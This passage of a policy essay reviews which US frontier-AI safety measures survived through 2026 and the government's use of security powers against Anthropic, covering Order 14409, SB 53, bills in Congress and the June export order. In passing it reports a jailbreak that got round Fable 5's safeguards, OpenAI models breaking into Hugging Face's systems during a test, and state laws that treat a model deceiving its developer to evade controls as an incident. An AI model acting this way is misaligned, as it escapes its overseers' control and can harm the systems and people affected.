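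An American rule would stop American companies from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. In the worked example, every American company would still lose 1.2 months to its foreign rival. As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests a credible common safety regime, under which developers would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China and the United States joined such a regime, both could spend less on keeping the other out. But they would first have to trust the inspections, because neither is likely to leave its best models exposed on the basis of a promise alone.

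The law should also set a standard that companies can meet. Requiring SL5 now would amount to banning frontier models. Legislators could instead require SL3 soon and SL4 by a later date, with outside testers to check both. Companies should pay for SL3 themselves, because they can buy most of what it requires and it mainly protects them from thieves who threaten their own business. It is harder to decide who should pay for SL4, but there is a decent case for government sharing the cost, because SL4 protects hospitals, armed forces and allied countries as well as shareholders, and it requires knowledge that only intelligence agencies have.

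## Which safety measures survived in United States policy

No federal law requires American developers to protect their model weights to SL3 or any other standard. The federal government introduced two sets of rules that dealt directly with weights, one in October 2023 and one in January 2025, and had dropped both by mid-May 2025. Under most of the measures that have lasted, the government asks developers for information or voluntary cooperation. Justifying safety measures on national security grounds has done less to help them survive than supporters of integration might expect.

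| Measure | Original justification | Cost to developers | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in President Biden's order, October 2023 | National defence and safe AI | Reports on training, test results and weight security | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The science of AI safety | Voluntary testing | The Commerce Department turned it into CAISI in June 2025 |
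| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Preventing catastrophes | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, weight security, liability | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Export rule on closed model weights, January 2025 | Keeping advanced AI from foreign adversaries | Licences for many transfers abroad | The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
| Federal research on interpretability and control, July 2025 | Reliable AI for defence and other high-stakes work | None | Still White House policy, as a recommendation |
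| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Transparency and public safety | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| Draft executive order, May 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Voluntary review of up to 90 days | Trump declined to sign it |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | In force, with the details unpublished |
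| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | From evaluations to full licensing | Before Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Outside evaluation | Anthropic is rewriting part of it |

### Two rules on model weights

Biden's order applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, more than any company was then known to have used. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety test results, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

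The order set no minimum level of security, so a developer could have complied even while reporting that it guarded its weights badly. But officials would have learned about each company's defences from the reports, and outsiders still lack that information. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls both sets of duties small compared with what the Trump administration has since assembled.

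Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and his administration described such policies as barriers to innovation. The reporting duties had a national security basis and required little more than paperwork, so it seems they should have been easy to keep.

The second rule came a week before Biden left office. It mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners. It exempted open-weight models. A developer could therefore avoid the licence by publishing its weights to everyone, including the adversaries the Commerce Department wanted to keep them from. That exemption made more sense when open-weight models were further behind closed ones.

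On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. On the same day it warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and against letting American chips train Chinese models, so it was still concerned about China. Its complaints were mostly about the limits on chips, but rescinding the rule also removed the controls on model weights. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what officials would have done with a rule on weights alone.

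### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute had no power to compel anyone, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet the department gave CAISI mostly national security work. It told the centre to test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden flaws in foreign models. It also told CAISI to resist what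 the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The old institute listed its concerns as national security, public safety and individual rights. Only national security has an obvious place in CAISI's instructions. That supports the worry that a security framing leads policymakers to neglect other harms, although the new administration disliked much of the work on those harms anyway and might have dropped it however it was framed.

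The testing itself continued. In 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with frontier developers for CAISI to test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Congress may also make the centre permanent. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill included an older bipartisan proposal to write CAISI into law and have it assess both American and competitors' systems. Without such a law, another Commerce Secretary could change CAISI's purpose as easily as Lutnick did.

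Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a research programme on interpretability and control, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cost developers nothing and produce research they could use. But a White House plan cannot appropriate money, so the proposal is better evidence that officials found the idea acceptable than that they gave it priority.

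### The order Trump declined to sign

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what Trump officials said and did about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. For months they had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and concentrated on overriding state safety laws.

Some officials now wanted much stronger measures. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that they publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reported that in mid-May officials were still weighing whether to give intelligence agencies a bigger role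 in assessing new models.

The result was a mild draft executive order, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It let developers volunteer their most capable models for government review for up to 90 days and ruled out any licensing requirement. It did not specify what would happen if the government found a model dangerous, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day before Trump was due to sign.

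The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony on 21 May. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he would do nothing to get "in the way of that lead", as Frazier and Rozenshtein report.

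Trump had heard objections from Sacks, who feared that voluntary review would become licensing. Lennett also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who pressured the White House overnight. Gizmodo relays an explanation from Politico that is unrelated to policy, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Trump's stated reason fits the competitiveness test exactly, but nobody outside the White House can tell how much it mattered.

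Both the industry and Trump's own supporters were divided. OpenAI reportedly backed the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign it. Days earlier, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for compulsory testing of advanced models.

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the earlier version and found two notable differences. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

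### What Order 14409 does

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own defences. It gave military and civilian agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems. It also calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

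The Treasury must form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Coordination is a sensible way to use a model like Mythos, because a hundred organisations scanning the same program separately would waste effort. The choice of the Treasury is more surprising. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the department is relatively new to AI, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that Bessent's personal influence explains its role.

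The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review of new models, which works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the NSA decides whether it is covered, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
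4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release, so a developer that follows every step could wait longer than 30 days to sell its model widely. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

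Shorter reviews also need fewer staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be reviewing six models at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. The shorter limit gives testers less time for each model, but it may be more realistic for a small agency.

The order says that nothing in its section on models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement this way anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow one.

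Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a future compulsory system would need an official test of when a model becomes dangerous, and that having one makes the order a sturdier foundation for review than Biden's. Sacks had worried about much the same thing.

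### What the tests leave out

The threshold for review depends only on what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". The order requires no tests for help with biological weapons, deception of a model's own developers, loss of control, ordinary accidents or bias. The models that are best at hacking are usually the best at other things too, so many dangerous models would probably qualify. Once the government has access, the order does not stop it from testing for other risks. But a specialised biology model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, however dangerous it was.

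The order also does very little about the theft of weights. Its statement of purpose promises to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", but no later section asks developers to protect anything. The security conditions on pre-release access cover the copies that companies give the government. These conditions are reasonable, since each extra copy is another target for spies, but they don't make the developer's own copy any safer.

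*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would exempt open-weight models from review, according to three people familiar with it. A criminal can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a given level of hacking ability is more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one. The exemption is therefore easier to explain by the White House's wish for American open models to spread than by the argument that open-weight models were less capable than the top American models.

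The order also has a gap for models used only inside a company. Its timeline starts only when a developer plans to release a model to partners, so a company could use a very capable model in its own research for months without telling anyone. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a model can cause harm without anyone deciding to release it. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to disclose any system that reaches the classified threshold, whatever its stage of development.

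The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The tests need some secrecy, because a developer or an enemy who knew the questions could prepare for them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts this but argues that the government should say which kinds of ability trigger review and how the NSA director reaches a decision. Publishing this information would give little help to a hacker.

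The White House has since started to look at some of the missing risks. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked for an incident-reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

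This is fairly good evidence for integration, because a body under the country's intelligence chief took up loss of control within months of an order that did not address it. The auditors could matter more than the 30-day review if they see internal models and can publish their findings.

### SB 53, a law without an enemy

California's first attempt at regulation, SB 1047, would have made developers write safety plans, protect their models against sophisticated attackers and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. State legislators then focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

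Newsom signed the result, SB 53, a year later. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

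Supporters defended SB 53 mainly as a matter of public safety and openness. The law covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, but a disaster counts whether a foreign agent, a criminal or the model itself causes it. It also covers some of what Order 14409 leaves out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act with a federal draft, and finds that only the state laws make it a reportable incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

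SB 53 also brought back part of Biden's reporting duty. Developers must describe publicly, not just to the Commerce Department, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. As in 2023, they do not have to meet any particular standard. The leading companies already published safety policies, so the law added little to their work, but it made those policies harder to drop or ignore.

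State AI laws survived strong opposition in Washington. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that in June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee tried to save a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by tying it to federal broadband money. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Despite this opposition, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

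In November 2026, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These measures would cost developers much more than publishing a plan, so their outcome will show whether a state can pass an expensive safety measure without a security argument.

### The bills in Congress

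Congress began with the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. DLA Piper counted three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could displace.

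Obernolte and Trahan took part of the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would have let the government suspend the development or release of a dangerous model. It would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains, but would have left states mostly free to regulate how people use AI.

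In November, Trahan's revised version made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also added the risk of recursive self-improvement, another name for the fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. That risk involves no foreign enemy, although a government could easily describe it as a security threat.

Two stronger proposals followed, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they ask of developers:

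- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways. It has one Republican backer.

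Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would be very hard to prove for loss of control, because the evidence may not be clear until the model has escaped.

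Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A developer might prefer court review in good faith because it distrusts the officials who would otherwise decide, and Anthropic had more reason than most for such distrust after the government's 12 June order against its models. But court review would also make it harder to stop any developer, including Anthropic, from releasing a dangerous model.

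### Does it help to name an enemy and keep costs low?

A common reading of this history is that safety measures survive if they name a foreign adversary and cost developers little. Eight of the measures in the table have been decided. Five of them cost developers little: Biden's reporting duties, the Safety Institute, the research programme, SB 53 and Order 14409. Four of those five survive in some form. SB 1047, the export rule and the 90-day review would have cost more, and none survives.

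Whether a measure relied on a security justification predicts its survival much less well. Five of the eight measures did (the reporting duties, the export rule, the research programme and both versions of the 2026 order), and two of those survive. Two of the three measures that relied mainly on other grounds also survive. This is only a rough check because there are so few cases, and someone who judged the costs differently would get different numbers. The May draft and the June order are nearly the same document, so they are hardly independent cases.

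The evidence supports the part about foreign adversaries even less, if that part means more than a general appeal to security. The export rule targeted adversaries most directly, and it lasted four months. Order 14409 refers to "adversaries" once, as thieves, and names no foreign country. Its tests measure what American models can do, regardless of who uses them. SB 53 has survived without targeting any adversary.

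The explanation that measures survive when they impose little burden has exceptions too. Biden's reporting duties were light and disappeared anyway, and the government imposed the export controls of 12 June 2026 even though they were extremely burdensome for Anthropic. But the two best comparisons both support the explanation. Newsom rejected a demanding bill and signed a lighter one a year later, and Trump turned down a 90-day review and accepted a 30-day one within two weeks. In each case the same person decided, and the basic justification had hardly changed.

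### Other explanations

The change of administration explains most of what happened in 2025. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and Biden's administration had also created the export rule and the Safety Institute. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, all three might well have survived with the same justifications and drawbacks. But the change of president can't explain why Trump's administration later moved towards review. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes how the administration rescinded Biden-era requirements and then began to intervene in particular companies without clear rules.

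The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of cost, because companies lobby hardest against the measures that would cost them most. Lobbying clearly mattered in May 2026, when a few calls helped stop an order that officials had spent weeks preparing. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. But lawmakers rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously, and Cooksey notes that the signed order kept many provisions the industry disliked. By October 2026 Leading the Future had reported a quarter with no new donations, while groups that favoured safety rules had become major funders. Lobbyists seem to have been better at weakening or delaying measures than at preventing them.

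The shock of Mythos, an American model, best explains why the White House changed course in 2026. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) links the draft order directly to concerns about models like it, and the tests cover the ability that made Mythos alarming. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, had scared Washington in January 2025, but the White House responded mainly by promising to build faster. A demonstration of what a model could do to the government's own computers apparently persuaded officials more than a rival's progress had.

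Cost and lobbying, not Mythos, explain why the review shrank to 30 days. It is plausible that the demonstration got a measure onto Trump's desk and that the industry's objections then determined how much the measure could require.

The public has seen no such demonstration of the need for weight security, although officials and companies keep warning that foreign spies could steal a frontier model. Bringing every developer up to SL3 would also cost far more than a voluntary 30-day review. A binding standard therefore looks unlikely without a publicly confirmed theft or a change in control of Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

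## What happened when security powers were used on AI developers

The Trump administration restrained AI developers without new legislation. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, issued an order that led the company to switch off its two best models for almost three weeks, and reportedly got three companies to pause part of their research. Congress could not have acted nearly as fast. But in the first case the Pentagon was objecting to limits that Anthropic had placed on its own model, and in the other two the government never published the standard it applied.

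### The Pentagon's demand

The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

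Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which closely follows a later court opinion, describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

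The government then went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, but expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, notes the apparent tension. Replacing software takes time, but six more months of service is hard to reconcile with a threat so urgent that the whole defence industry had to cut ties immediately.

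On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. The broader one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the act "rarely used" and points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

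The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

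Michael's worry was reasonable, because an officer who plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that it will still work the next day. The America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

But the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to set limits. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight. But Khlaaf and Myers West wanted legislatures, courts and the public to set the acceptable risk, and here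 a cabinet secretary tried to set it with a contract clause and a three-day deadline.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review decisions under the 2018 Act. In San Francisco, it challenged Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the narrower law. Anthropic said it was being shut out for disagreeing with the administration and that every contractor with unpopular views was at risk, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

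Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had submitted the evidence behind its decisions, which Lin called "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and described the supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin objected to using powers outside the contract to punish a company for refusing its terms.

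The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

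Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two judges in the majority. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that the person's motive is irrelevant, though he did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch for Claude, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

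Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation, while Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for publicly supporting AI regulation.

Katsas was right that a developer can change what its next model will do, but so can every AI developer, and a model trained to refuse to write malicious code also denies its users a function. On his reading, almost any safeguard could make its developer a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon disliked it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, since it appears in the Act beside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands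 or risk the same label. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

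The exclusion may have protected the Pentagon from an unreliable supplier, but it is hard to see how it made AI safer. It removed a developer that insisted on two limits and encouraged others not to ask for any. The government also didn't consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA, which is part of the same department, was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos.

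### The order of 12 June

In June the government made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. The company had just put Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, on general sale. Only selected customers could use Mythos itself. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might have let criminals use Fable for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

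Commerce Secretary Lutnick placed both models under export controls at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable's launch and ten days after Trump signed Order 14409. Anthropic had to block all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff.

Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. People open an account with an email address, and nobody asks for their nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but customers can easily disguise it, and it doesn't show that an engineer working in San Francisco is Canadian. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

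The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Small Wars Journal, the government said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic called it a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared. The R Street Institute describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which is ordinary work for a defender. Both accounts could be true, because an attacker also begins by finding flaws and can then exploit them instead of fixing them.

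R Street adds that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. That is a good reason to doubt the order, but it isn't conclusive, because the same jailbreak would have been more dangerous in Fable if Fable was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The government could have published a comparison of the two models without describing the jailbreak, but Anthropic said the letter included no specific national security reason.

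The cybersecurity experts who asked the government to lift the order for the sake of defenders also wanted an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 1 July Anthropic restored general access to Fable. Other developers can't tell from the phrase "appropriate safeguards" what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

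OpenAI did not wait for one. Also on 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers. The administration reportedly approved a full launch on 8 July, so the request delayed it by about twelve days.

Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI is evidence against this, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. But OpenAI could plan its launch around the request, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

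### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China. It had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product already on sale.

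It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Export controls usually apply when an item crosses a border. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable sends a question to a server in the United States and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on the server, so she cannot copy the model, study it or run it without Anthropic. On this view, Anthropic is selling a service rather than exporting the model.

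The counterargument is that the customer gets the model's abilities, which are what officials care about. If a foreign intelligence agency can use Fable to find flaws in a power company's software, it hardly matters where the weights are. The concept of a "deemed export" in export law also helps the government's case. When a company reveals controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned deemed exports.

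Using a model is still different from learning how it works. A foreign engineer who reads the design of a jet engine could help build one in their own country, but someone who asks Fable to correct a program learns almost nothing about how to build Fable. The government would have a stronger case if it controlled particular answers, such as working attack code, but then the order would not need to cover people asking for help with spreadsheets. Reddie calls the question unsettled, and the government withdrew the controls before any court could rule on it.

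Commerce had also announced in May 2025 that it was dropping its rule on exporting closed model weights. A year later it stopped foreigners from sending questions to a model whose weights had never left the country. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not been restricted in this way because nobody can contain them after publication. The government therefore had more control over a model that its developer was already guarding than over models that anyone can download.

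### Licensing without a licence

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare that the government now had a proven kill switch for frontier AI but no rules for when to use it. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, he accepts that export law offers a plausible basis for the order but objects that nobody independent judged the danger and that no technical standard existed for judging it. He also found it ironic that, days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should have this kind of power, with protections against arbitrary use.

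The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but points to the steps' combined effect. The government tests models under an unpublished framework, helps to choose who gets them first, and has shown that it can withdraw a model from sale. After 12 June, a developer asked to delay a launch had good reason to agree. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could secretly use such power to give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or to hold back a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested.

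These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center opposes Trump on most subjects. R Street, which favours free markets, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse where inspectors can count missiles, and that nobody can stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. It also objects that the government used the controls selectively, without notice or published criteria, and it expects later administrations to keep them for use against any company that becomes inconvenient.

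The objection about chokepoints applies more strongly to the ban on foreigners than to export controls in general. The order did stop misuse of Fable through Anthropic's servers because the company shut out everybody, but the company could not have shut out only foreigners.

A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, gave a general defence in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. He said the administration was working with industry leaders to balance innovation against security concerns affecting America and its allies, and that Trump remained committed to American dominance in AI. He did not explain why the jailbreak justified the order. A better defence would be that officials who hear of a possible cyber weapon on a Friday afternoon cannot wait for a full scientific review, and that they eased the restrictions within two weeks. This is a fair defence of the first weekend,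 but a weaker one of the days that followed.

The order also fits badly with the administration's wish to spread American AI abroad. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on particular models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, because people can use them with relatively little risk. But he thought no other country was close enough to the US in chips and data centres to worry Washington much.

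### The NSA's request to pause research

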